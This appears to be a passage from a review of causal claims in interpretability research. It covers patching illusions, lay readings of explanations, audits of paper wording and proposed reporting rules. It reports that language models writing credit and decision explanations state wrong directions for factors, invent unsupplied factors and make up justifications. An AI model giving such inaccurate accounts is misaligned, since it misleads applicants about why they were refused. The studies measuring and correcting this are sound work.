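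They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. Each direction was meant to represent which name comes first in the sentence. They trained one in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A fall of more than 100% in the table means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

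| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the Name Mover Heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

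Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself. That part varied with the order of the names, and patching transferred its variation to another part that does influence the output but is normally almost constant. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of name order.

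Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these effects are real facts about how networks represent information, and that the test can reject even a faithful direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper with hidden units (x, 0, x) and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the input to the output, so patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. After they removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch raised the output only to 1.8.

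That drop depends on a scaling choice. The original paper defines patching for directions of length one, and the part that remains is shorter. If we rescale it to length one, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the faithful direction passes. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden units, which makes the remaining part the same for both directions. This toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates faithful directions from illusory ones.

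Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the fall in preference, since patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. If a model's probability for the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, its preference falls by about half while its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that reliably shifts half the preference is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found name order in the residual stream, with 70% of answers changing as intended there and almost none in the MLP layer.

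The deeper disagreement is about what the MLP layer does when nobody intervenes. It may take no part in the task, or it may contain two signals about name order that cancel out. Patching the whole layer has almost no effect in either case. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but find cancellation less likely, partly because they could still find a direction with a strong effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This is their best argument, because random weights can't contain a learned mechanism. It shows that DAS can find an effective direction even in a layer that learned nothing about the task.

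*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz) gives a more general reason not to treat a larger effect as better evidence. It proves that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole:

effect of the whole ≈ effect of the part + effect of the rest

If patching a part changes the output by 3 and patching the whole changes it by 1, patching the rest must change it by about −2. Patching the part alone has a larger effect because it leaves out the rest, which would have opposed it. The part need not represent the concept more cleanly.

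On movie reviews, a DAS direction just before the output of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, instead of making the new answer as likely as possible. Across 14 models, this removed most of the excess at that point in the network. So the size of a trained direction's effect depends heavily on what the researcher trained it to do. They recommend comparing that effect with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training.

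By that comparison, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has an excess (140.7% against 123.6%). The case for it is instead that it closely matches the direction that most changes the Name Mover Heads' attention, and that the S-Inhibition Heads write to it.

### Whether the mechanism is the only one

Even if a set of components is sufficient for a behaviour and removing it destroys the behaviour, another set, or a different description of the same components, could pass the same tests. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that interventions usually narrow the possibilities to a group of explanations that fit all the results. They compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, patching the whole MLP layer can't distinguish between the two possible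 accounts of it.

A behaviour can also have different mechanisms in models with the same design. All 50 versions of the fly network share the same wiring and training task. Dhawan silenced two groups of cells, T4 and T5, that biologists associate with motion detection. Afterwards, 40 versions matched their original behaviour on at most two of eight test movies, but two versions still matched it on six. Silencing the cells may have disrupted behaviour partly by removing direct inputs to the part of the network that produces its motion estimates.

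Dhawan then searched each of the 50 versions for a small set of cell types that would preserve the direction preferences of the T4 and T5 cells, and found one in 25 of them. Dhawan checked six of these sets further, and only two still passed when the strength of the responses also had to be within a factor of two of the original. So a set can be sufficient under one definition of the behaviour but not under a slightly stricter one.

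All 25 successful sets included the cell type Mi1, and 23 included TmY15, but much of the rest varied from one version to the next. Many separately trained networks therefore support the claim that Mi1 helps preserve these direction preferences, but a claim about a complete set applies only to the version in which Dhawan found it.

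## How readers and language models turn scores into causal accounts

Someone who retells a finding about one network or one set of prompts may leave out those limits. Most people affected by a model see its attribution scores only in a simplified form, such as a chart or a written explanation. They may read a causal claim into this simplified form, and an explanation written by a language model may already contain one.

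### How explanations changed people's advice

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether explaining a prediction changes what people believe about the world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend who wants a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some were plausible causes of a high salary (an advanced degree), some probably irrelevant (an office plant), and some more likely to result from one (a penthouse apartment).

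One group heard nothing about AI. Another group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group got the same prediction with a counterfactual explanation for each factor, describing a change that would have led to a different prediction. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted at least £30,000.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected people with it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The group shown explanations recommended the actions more strongly than the other two groups did (P < 0.001), but it did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the group shown only the prediction did (P = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have changed what people thought would happen if Tom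 acted, but not their beliefs about who earns more. The explanations were only about the system's prediction, so advising Tom to buy a plant also assumes that his salary would change along with the prediction.

The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report an effect size of 0.03, meaning that the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. The usual formula for their test is

η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k)

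where H is the test statistic (27 for the recommendations), k is the number of groups and n is the number of observations. The result is 0.03 only if n is 837, which counts each person's nine ratings as separate observations. With n = 93, it would be 0.28. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so counting them separately makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is. It is therefore reassuring that the explanations had the same effect in a second experiment, with 271 people.

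In that experiment, about half the participants also read a note. For those who saw explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were about these correlations too. Reading it made them less willing to recommend the actions (P = 0.01). Tešić and Hahn don't give the size of this effect, but the P-value allows a rough estimate. If they again counted each rating separately, a random rating from participants who saw explanations without the note would be higher than one from those who also read the note about 55% of the time. With no effect, this would be 50%.

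The note did not remove all of the AI system's influence. In this larger experiment, the prediction alone made people more willing to recommend the actions, and the note made no significant difference to people who saw only the prediction. In Tešić and Hahn's detailed comparisons, people who saw both the explanations and the note gave ratings similar to those of people who saw only the prediction. They still recommended the actions more strongly than people who had heard nothing about AI (P ≤ 0.002).

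All of this concerns counterfactual explanations, not importance scores. A bar chart of scores could have a weaker effect, because a sentence about what would have happened if Tom had owned a plant already describes an action and its result, while a bar labelled "office plant" describes neither. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested importance scores, but measured people's decisions, not their causal beliefs. The scores helped little and sometimes led to worse decisions.

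People also seem to like counterfactual explanations. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared them with causal explanations in a study of 127 people. Participants were more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more, but predicted the system's decisions no more accurately with them.

### What people do with importance scores

The closest evidence on importance scores comes from interviews. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, showed 32 people without technical training a set of mock-up explanations, including a bar chart of feature importance. Everyone found the chart easy to understand, but some assumed that the bars showed causes, usually when they were looking for a way to improve an outcome such as their risk of diabetes.

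One participant saw that body weight had a higher score than exercise and decided to "focus on changing what I ate" instead of going to the gym every day. This plan makes sense only if losing weight lowers the risk of diabetes, a longer bar means a larger benefit, and diet is the better way to lose weight. Some of this may be true, but the chart couldn't show it, and the researchers had filled the chart with placeholder content.

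Jin and colleagues don't report how many people read the chart this way. They also asked participants to choose explanations that would help them lower their risk, which invites a causal reading. Some participants read a curve of predicted house price against floor area more carefully. One pointed out that a small, newer house can sell for more than a large, old one, and wanted the curve to keep all other features close to those of the participant's own house. Jin and colleagues suggest warning users that changing an important feature may not change the real outcome, which is similar to the note Tešić and Hahn tested.

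People who know machine learning may be more cautious. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) showed SHAP plots and two other kinds of chart to eight experts in business processes, four of whom also knew machine learning. In one scenario, a model predicted whether patients would recover quickly from a fracture, and the experts were asked whether they would recommend rehabilitation. One of the four who knew machine learning refused to do part of the tasks, saying "we don't have anything to make recommendations here". This expert thought that being young probably does speed up recovery, but based this on general knowledge, not the plot. The other three gave recommendations with caveats, while the four who didn't know machine learning made clear recommendations more readily.

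One expert from the second group saw a score of −0.15 for a patient without rehabilitation and wondered whether the score would be +0.85 with it. In a linear model, +0.85 would be right only if 15% of the patients in the reference data had rehabilitation. If half of them did, the score with rehabilitation would be +0.15. Either number would describe the effect on the model's prediction, not how well rehabilitation works.

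The difference between the groups is tentative because there were only eight participants. The plots may also have encouraged caution, because Rizzi and colleagues labelled the SHAP values as correlations. SHAP values aren't correlations, but the label probably reminded the machine-learning experts that correlation is not causation. Some of the other participants had to ask what the label meant.

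### A credit explanation that contradicted its evidence

Companies can also have a language model write the explanation from the scores. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built such a system for consumer loans. They trained a model to predict default, combined its SHAP and LIME scores, and passed the four largest to Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. They listed each factor in the prompt with a signed number and described it as increasing or decreasing the risk.

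One audited explanation concerned a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The predicted probability of default was 94%. Phi-2 wrote that the risk was high because of the applicant's age, income and home ownership status, and that the purpose of the loan increased it further.

Only the statement about home ownership matched the scores. The scores for the venture (−0.072), income (−0.057) and age (−0.009) were all negative, so these factors lowered the predicted risk. The largest score by far was for the size of the loan (+0.330), which Phi-2 didn't mention. Pratama and Tseng say that age was not among the four factors in the prompt, so the model invented that claim rather than reversing a direction it had been given.

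Pratama and Tseng conclude that a constrained prompt is not enough to keep an explanation faithful, but the prompt they print was not very constrained, because it doesn't tell the model to keep to the directions supplied. They also asked for a comparison with typical cases and a recommendation, and the scores for one applicant can't support either. Phi-2 supplied the comparison, writing that the case resembled other high-risk cases in income and home ownership. Pratama and Tseng say that this is one documented failure, not an estimate of how often such failures occur.

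### Whether unstable scores explain the errors

Pratama and Tseng partly blame the scores themselves. For 100 applicants, they calculated the share of each feature's SHAP values that had the more common sign. It was 0.79 for venture loans but only 0.53 for income, which they describe as close to a coin flip. They take this to mean that the direction of income's effect is unstable.

Income could have the same effect on every applicant and still give this result, because in a linear model a feature's SHAP value changes sign at the feature's average. If 53% of applicants earned less than the average, the share would be 0.53.

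A high share doesn't show that an effect is stable either. The data have six loan purposes. If one applicant in six wanted a venture loan and the effect was steady, the other five would have scores of the opposite sign, for a share of 0.83, close to the 0.79 that Pratama and Tseng found. They suggest that income may raise the risk when the loan is large and lower it otherwise, but the share is consistent with both such an interaction and a steady effect. Plotting each applicant's score against their income would be a better test.

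Differences between applicants can't have misled Phi-2, which was given the scores of only one. A more relevant problem is that Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP values with LIME scores, which are supposed to be slopes. If the risk falls steadily as income rises, an applicant with a below-average income has a positive SHAP value but a negative slope, so the average of the two could have either sign.

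Pratama and Tseng also suggest that Phi-2's prior beliefs overrode the evidence. This may explain what it wrote about the venture loan, since people generally think of new businesses as risky. It doesn't explain what Phi-2 wrote about income, which contradicted both the prior belief Pratama and Tseng describe, "high income is good", and this applicant's score, in which income lowered the risk. A simpler explanation is that Phi-2 had to justify a high risk and treated the factors it mentioned as reasons for it. One case can't establish this, but a larger study found the same pattern.

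### How often language models get the direction wrong

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. Each model wrote 400 explanations, each based on a person's details and the three largest SHAP values for the decision. Another language model extracted the claims from these explanations, and the researchers compared them with the data in the prompt.

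| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The failure in the credit audit is therefore typical of small models but not of strong ones. Still, even the best model got 1.4% of directions wrong. Each explanation covers three factors, so between about 1% and 4% of its explanations had at least one wrong direction. At that rate, a lender that sent 10,000 refusals could mislead hundreds of people.

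When a language model got a factor's direction wrong, 86% of the time it presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models made this mistake with 51% to 59% of the helpful factors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%. These figures imply that about 40% of all the factors were helpful. A model that called every factor a reason for the unfavourable decision would have been right about 60% of the time, so the small models' scores of 71% and 76% are less impressive than they look.

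Van den Bulck and colleagues identify two reasons for these errors. One is that language models' explanations favour prior assumptions. In the data on promotions, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases because it associated longer experience with "stability and commitment". More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the stated direction of the most important factor was correct for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

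The other reason is that a model may invent a justification when the scores don't supply one. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three of the largest scores pointed towards passing. Two of the language models described these strengths as weaknesses and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

Some explanations included causal claims about features that had no score. Although the prompt specified that the predictive model had not used the students' health, GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in some explanations, almost always when it was poor. Nearly half of these mentions were claims that health affected the outcome. For one student, it wrote that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school", which may be true but played no part in the decision.

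Language models also describe scores for a network's internal components. In the 2026 paper *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B explained which parts of a text mattered to a model and which circuits were involved. Automatic checks against the underlying data confirmed 181 of 204 claims about the text (89%) and 297 of 308 claims about circuits (96%). Even a confirmed claim about a circuit can overstate the evidence if the circuit is incomplete.

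### What automatic checks can catch

Pratama and Tseng recommend checking every explanation in three ways before anyone sees it. The membership check tests whether the explanation names only features in the prompt. The direction check tests whether each stated direction matches the sign of the score, and the coverage check tests whether the explanation mentions the feature with the largest score. Phi-2's explanation failed all three checks. If an explanation fails any of them, the system should use a fixed template instead.

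They say the checks need no further model calls, but software must first extract the claims from free text, and other researchers use a language model for that. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their extractions by hand and found mistakes in six. *How good is my story?* (2024), which introduced automatic checks of rank, direction and value, reports that its extraction model flagged errors in 8 of 60 explanations written by people.

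A language model can also use the results of a check to correct its explanation. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 explanations, each covering four features. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the claims, a simple program listed the mismatches, and Claude then revised the text. After two revisions, the number of explanations with errors had fallen from 30 to 3, and no wrong directions remained. Telling the model exactly how to fix each error worked less well, leaving 8 or 9 faulty explanations. Because the same model extracted the claims and wrote the revisions, these counts would miss any error that it consistently misread.

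He and Martens state that the main limitation of such checks is that they assume the scores describe the model correctly. The checks also don't test whether the scores support the causal meaning a reader will take from the text. For example, "income lowered the model's estimate of the risk" and "income lowered the risk" both pass the direction check, although only the first is a claim about the model.

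The direction check can even reject a true statement about an effect. In the loan simulation described earlier, John had no late payments and got a positive score for that feature. Because the score is positive, the check would reject "late payments make approval less likely", which is true in the simulation. It would accept "late payments raised John's chance of approval", which suggests the opposite.

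Readers can also mistake an accurate explanation for advice. In the German loan data that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini always got this wrong, while the two best models usually described it correctly. An applicant who read the correct description might conclude that a worse credit history would help, but the score doesn't show what would happen if their history got worse.

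Explanations that pass all three checks can also leave out important causes. In Pratama and Tseng's data, an earlier default had almost no importance of its own, ranking sixteenth of seventeen features. They explain that the lender's internal loan grade already takes earlier defaults into account. An explanation could therefore correctly name the grade as a reason for refusal without telling the applicant that an earlier default had worsened the grade.

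## How often papers claim more than their methods show, and what reports should state

Language models often add causal claims when they turn scores into explanations, and researchers do the same when they write up their results. Of the 150 business papers described earlier, 42% drew conclusions about real outcomes from scores that explain only a model. Two groups have looked for similar problems in research on the insides of neural networks, one by grading the wording of claims and the other by checking for missing assumptions.

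### Grading the wording

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 and graded each claim on Pearl's three levels, once for its method and once for its wording. Probing counted as association, while ablation, patching and steering counted as intervention. Only methods such as tests of whether a component is necessary or unique counted as counterfactual. The grade for wording depended mostly on the verb.

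| Level | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Association | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher level than its method. If a researcher trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" a concept, the gap is two levels. If a researcher patches some attention heads and calls them "the circuit", the gap is one level.

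Of the 185 claims with both grades, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23 (12.4% of all claims). Joshi and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole papers, because claims from the same paper tend to be alike, and got a range of 44% to 63% for the share of claims with a gap. All 23 claims with wording two levels too strong were among the 36 whose methods show only association. Gaps were about as common in the rest of the papers (52.9%) as in the abstracts (53.3%), so a shortage of space doesn't explain them.

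No method in the sample got the top grade, so every "encodes" or "computes" counted as a gap, however good the evidence was. That is fair for "the circuit", which suggests that no other set of components would work, but less fair for "encodes". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", and their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. An author could follow the checklist, write that a layer encodes a concept because a probe found it there, and still get the largest possible gap in the audit. If all 23 two-level gaps came from this word, treating it as a claim about association would lower the overall rate to 41%.

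When Joshi and colleagues excluded the 12 gaps that came only from the word "the" or from a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%. They ignored hedging when grading, so "may encode" got the same grade as "encodes", but they noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap.

### How much depends on the grader

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main grading, with some human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16% of the claims, mostly about where in the paper a claim appeared. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including Opus 4.5, grade all 186 claims with the same instructions.

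They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, against their preset target of 0.6. All seven models gave the wording the same grade for only 34% of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% in DeepSeek V3's grades to 66% in Mistral Large's, and averaged 51%.

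When Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a single fixed prompt, it found gaps in 41.9% of claims instead of 53.5%. This is below the 44% to 63% range because that range accounts only for which papers were sampled, not for the choice of grader. "About half" is therefore a reasonable summary, but a different grader could easily have found gaps in a third or two thirds of claims. The models may also make similar judgments, since they all learned from the same research literature.

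Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, because it measures only how a reader could interpret the wording. One paper they used to calibrate the graders described its work as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, which was more than its methods could show, but several groups have since replicated its findings. Modest wording doesn't guarantee that a result is true either, since an author can describe a false result as a correlation.

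### Missing assumptions

An author can choose the right verb and still omit the assumptions behind a causal claim. Lin and Liu looked for such omissions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which covers ten papers about circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them all.

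None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more partly did so. A validation score measures how well an explanation fits, for example how much of a behaviour a circuit preserves. In the earlier example where either of two paths is enough, restoring path A alone brings back the whole behaviour, which gives A a perfect score but doesn't show that it is the only path.

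The missing sections are weak evidence by themselves, because researchers in this field don't usually write them. The coding also looks too harsh in at least one case. Lin and Liu record no test of assumptions in Wang and colleagues' paper on GPT-2 small's name task, and they list two assumptions it should have stated: that the circuit includes every path, and that patching does not activate parallel paths. But Wang and colleagues tested for missing parts and reported backup heads, as described earlier, so they addressed both assumptions under other names.

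Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. They found that 19 used a validation score in place of an assumption under a strict rule, and 26 did under a permissive one. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so the coders were bound to find none in the 30 papers. Lin and Liu acknowledge not coding the full texts but still call this finding robust.

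The counts of 19 and 26 have a related problem, because an author who explained the assumptions in the main text would be counted the same as one who never mentioned them. The coders also agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging whether the authors disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement supports their case, since clear statements would be easy to code, but the coders hadn't read the part of the paper where most authors would put them.

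### What abstracts leave out

Coders who read only abstracts can miss a study's causal aim. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 60 studies published in *The BMJ* in 2018 that had followed people over time without assigning treatments. The reviewers judged that 29 abstracts used causal language consistently, 19 consistently avoided it and 12 (20%) were inconsistent. When they read the full texts, they found that 11 of the 19 studies with non-causal abstracts had used causal methods or discussed matters such as biological plausibility, which suggests that those studies did have a causal aim.

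The 20% is not comparable with the 53.5% that Joshi and colleagues found, because Olarte Parra and colleagues checked whether the wording was consistent within each abstract. A study with causal wording throughout counted as consistent even if its methods could not support that wording. In nine of the 12 inconsistent abstracts, the stated aim was to examine an association but the conclusion was causal.

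Eleven of the 12 were already inconsistent when submitted, so peer review did not cause the problem. It is unknown whether peer review often fixes it, because the comparison did not include inconsistent submissions that became consistent before publication. In the remaining case, "impact" in the submitted abstract became "association" in the published one. The authors still reported estimates adjusted for other factors, so the change made their aim less clear.

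Olarte Parra and colleagues oppose simply avoiding causal words. Researchers who report an association between a risk factor and a disease, then recommend prevention programmes that target the factor, have made a causal claim without using causal language. A rule that covered only verbs would allow the same thing in interpretability papers. An author could change "this feature controls refusal" to "this feature correlates with refusal" and still advise developers to edit the feature.

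### The proposed rules

Lin and Liu want conferences to require five disclosures:

1. The abstract states whether the claim is causal or about association.
2. If it is causal, the abstract names the strategy that identifies the cause, such as activation patching.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors report a test, show how the result changes if the assumption is false, or say what finding would count against it.
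5. The authors explain how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

They apply these rules to the GPT-2 circuit and name three assumptions. Two are about paths, and the other is that the difference between the two names' scores properly measures the behaviour. The fifth disclosure would have been useful here, because the authors' own results show that the first assumption is false. They could have written that these 26 heads account for most of the behaviour on these sentences and that other heads also contribute.

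The checklist from Joshi and colleagues has seven items and is quicker to complete. The author states the quantity measured, the level of the method, the level of the claim, and whether the method's level is at least as high as the claim's. The author also lists the alternatives that the evidence leaves open, the settings varied, and the models and tasks to which the result applies. If the claim is on a higher level than the method, the author should add an experiment or weaken the wording.

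Some answers depend on definitions that Joshi and colleagues have not settled. Besides the disagreement over "encodes", in the audit they count swapping parts of activations between runs as an intervention, but in the checklist they count it as counterfactual evidence.

For scores like SHAP values, Sarpong and Commey propose ten items. The first five specify the calculation:

- the model and the output to explain
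- the features, and whether the display shows signed or absolute scores
- the reference value
- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the path or the sampling method

The others cover the method's mathematical guarantees, its approximation error, a check that the scores change when the model's weights are randomized, a measure of how well the scores fit the model, and the known ways the method can fail.

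They use an example about credit risk to show how short such a report can be. The model has 14 features, the reference is 1,000 records from the training data, and the SHAP values are exact. In the last item, they note that income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated at 0.71, which affects how the method shares credit between them. But they don't state whether the scores are signed or absolute, either here or in their second example, about images, although the second item requires it. A reader of either report could not tell whether a high score meant that a feature raised the output.

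In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, their guidance for clinical prediction models, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) suggest repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets and rejecting a model if its most influential features change direction. They also state that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects, and want researchers to check separately whether the important features are plausible causes.

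Neither check would have revealed the mistakes in the simulation of software subscribers. The misleading link between bug reports and renewals would probably have had the same direction in nearly every resample, and advertising would have seemed a plausible cause of renewals.

### When stating the settings is not enough

Reporting all the settings lets another analyst repeat a result, but it doesn't show whether different settings would have led to a different claim. Mahale (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small's name task in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same description.

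Mahale used 15,840 combinations of settings to search for circuits. Each setting came from published software, and the settings covered choices such as how to ablate a connection, how to measure success and how large the circuit should be. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

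Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the next (28%) described a small one mainly in late layers. The measure of success mattered most, but even with the same measure, the statements differed 59.4% of the time.

Part of this disagreement is about circuit size, which depends on a threshold the analyst sets. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size by layer alone, the figure fell to 27.1%. For random circuits it was 38.2%, so the searches do better than chance. But an analyst who changed the settings would still have a substantial chance of naming a different part of the network. Mahale gave unusual combinations of settings the same weight as popular ones, so analysts in practice might agree more often. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

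*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends that researchers repeat a circuit search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and report the average Jaccard index. The index is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 89 have an index of 89/111, or 0.80, which is roughly the minimum the paper proposes for calling a circuit stable. Across Mahale's settings, the average index was 0.14.

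Resampling the prompts would probably have missed most of that instability. When Mahale compared only searches that used the same random sample of prompts, the statements differed almost as often as before. The 2025 paper also recommends varying the kind of intervention, which would be a better test of the circuits in Mahale's study.

### A short report on one result

The proposed lists overlap, and the items that matter most for directional and causal claims fit into seven lines. One of the seven, the share of scores whose direction an intervention confirmed, is in none of the lists. Der and colleagues found that this share was near 100% for the strongest edges of their attribution graphs.

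A study of attention heads shows why reports should state direction on a separate line. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a model could classify every string correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. Strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but are wrongly nested, show which rule a model has learned.

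Some models had attention heads that marked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones so far. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, which could suggest that the heads carry out the rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols.

There were two main types of these heads. One type always attended more to the positions that broke the rule. Models with these heads became less accurate after the change, as expected. The other type, which was far more common, attended to either those positions or the other positions, depending on the last bracket in the string. Models with these heads became more accurate, so the heads had been working against the rule. Changing heads one at a time gave the same pattern.

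| What to state | Entry for the bracket models |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Whether a model has a head that marks nesting violations in at least 80% of the relevant strings |
| Sign convention | None; attention weights are never negative |
| Reference value | Models without such a head, for the prediction; equal attention to all earlier symbols, for the intervention |
| Intervention performed | Replacing the learned attention in every head and measuring accuracy on new strings |
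| Share of signs confirmed | One of the two types of head supported the rule; the more common type worked against it |
| Added assumptions | For the prediction, new models come from similar training; for the causal claim, the change removes only the attention pattern in question |
| Wording allowed | "Models with these heads usually follow the nesting rule", but not "these heads make models follow the rule" |

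Without the fifth line, a reader could accept the prediction and assume the wrong cause. The table also shows where the evidence is incomplete. A quarter of the heads of the more common type behaved differently on new strings than on ordinary ones, so the heads that predicted a model's behaviour were not always of the same type during the intervention.

### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think interpretability should not aim at causal explanations. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose practical tasks related to their final goal and judge methods by how well the methods do on those tasks. If steering makes a model refuse dangerous requests, it may not matter whether the steering direction is the model's concept of refusal.

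Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is evidence about other conditions only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which worked on familiar data but failed when the data changed. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) add in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that someone still has to define what it means for a method to work and record whether it does.

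The pragmatic view is right that a method can be useful without a known mechanism, as with the misuse probes described earlier. The reporting rules allow for this, since "steering raised the refusal rate on these prompts" names the intervention, the outcome and the scope without claiming a mechanism. The rules matter when a company claims to have found how the model represents refusal and concludes that the method will also work on new kinds of requests. Even then, testing the method on new requests may be easier than proving that the representation is unique.

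Li and colleagues make a different case for non-causal research, arguing that predicting a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs is worthwhile in itself and that causal tests can mislead. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

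They also trained 79 models to turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow on new sentences, but ablating the heads that produced the pattern left that behaviour essentially unchanged.

This is good evidence against treating causal tests as the only measure of understanding, and against trusting an ablation run on one kind of data. It doesn't justify causal wording, because "predicts" accurately describes what Li and colleagues found. They could learn which patterns predict which rules because they had trained hundreds of small models on tasks with known rules, but a developer with one large language model has no such collection.

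### The risk of boilerplate

Authors may also treat a disclosure rule as a formality. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty ones, and they offer templates for each method. But they say authors can copy these templates into their papers, which makes empty statements easier to write. Numbers from an experiment, such as the share of signs confirmed, are harder to copy from a template.

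Lin and Liu also answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and not a causal science by saying that their rules apply only to papers that use causal language, so authors can avoid the rules by describing their results without it. The *BMJ* review shows the weakness of this exemption, since authors can remove the causal language and still make recommendations that assume causation.

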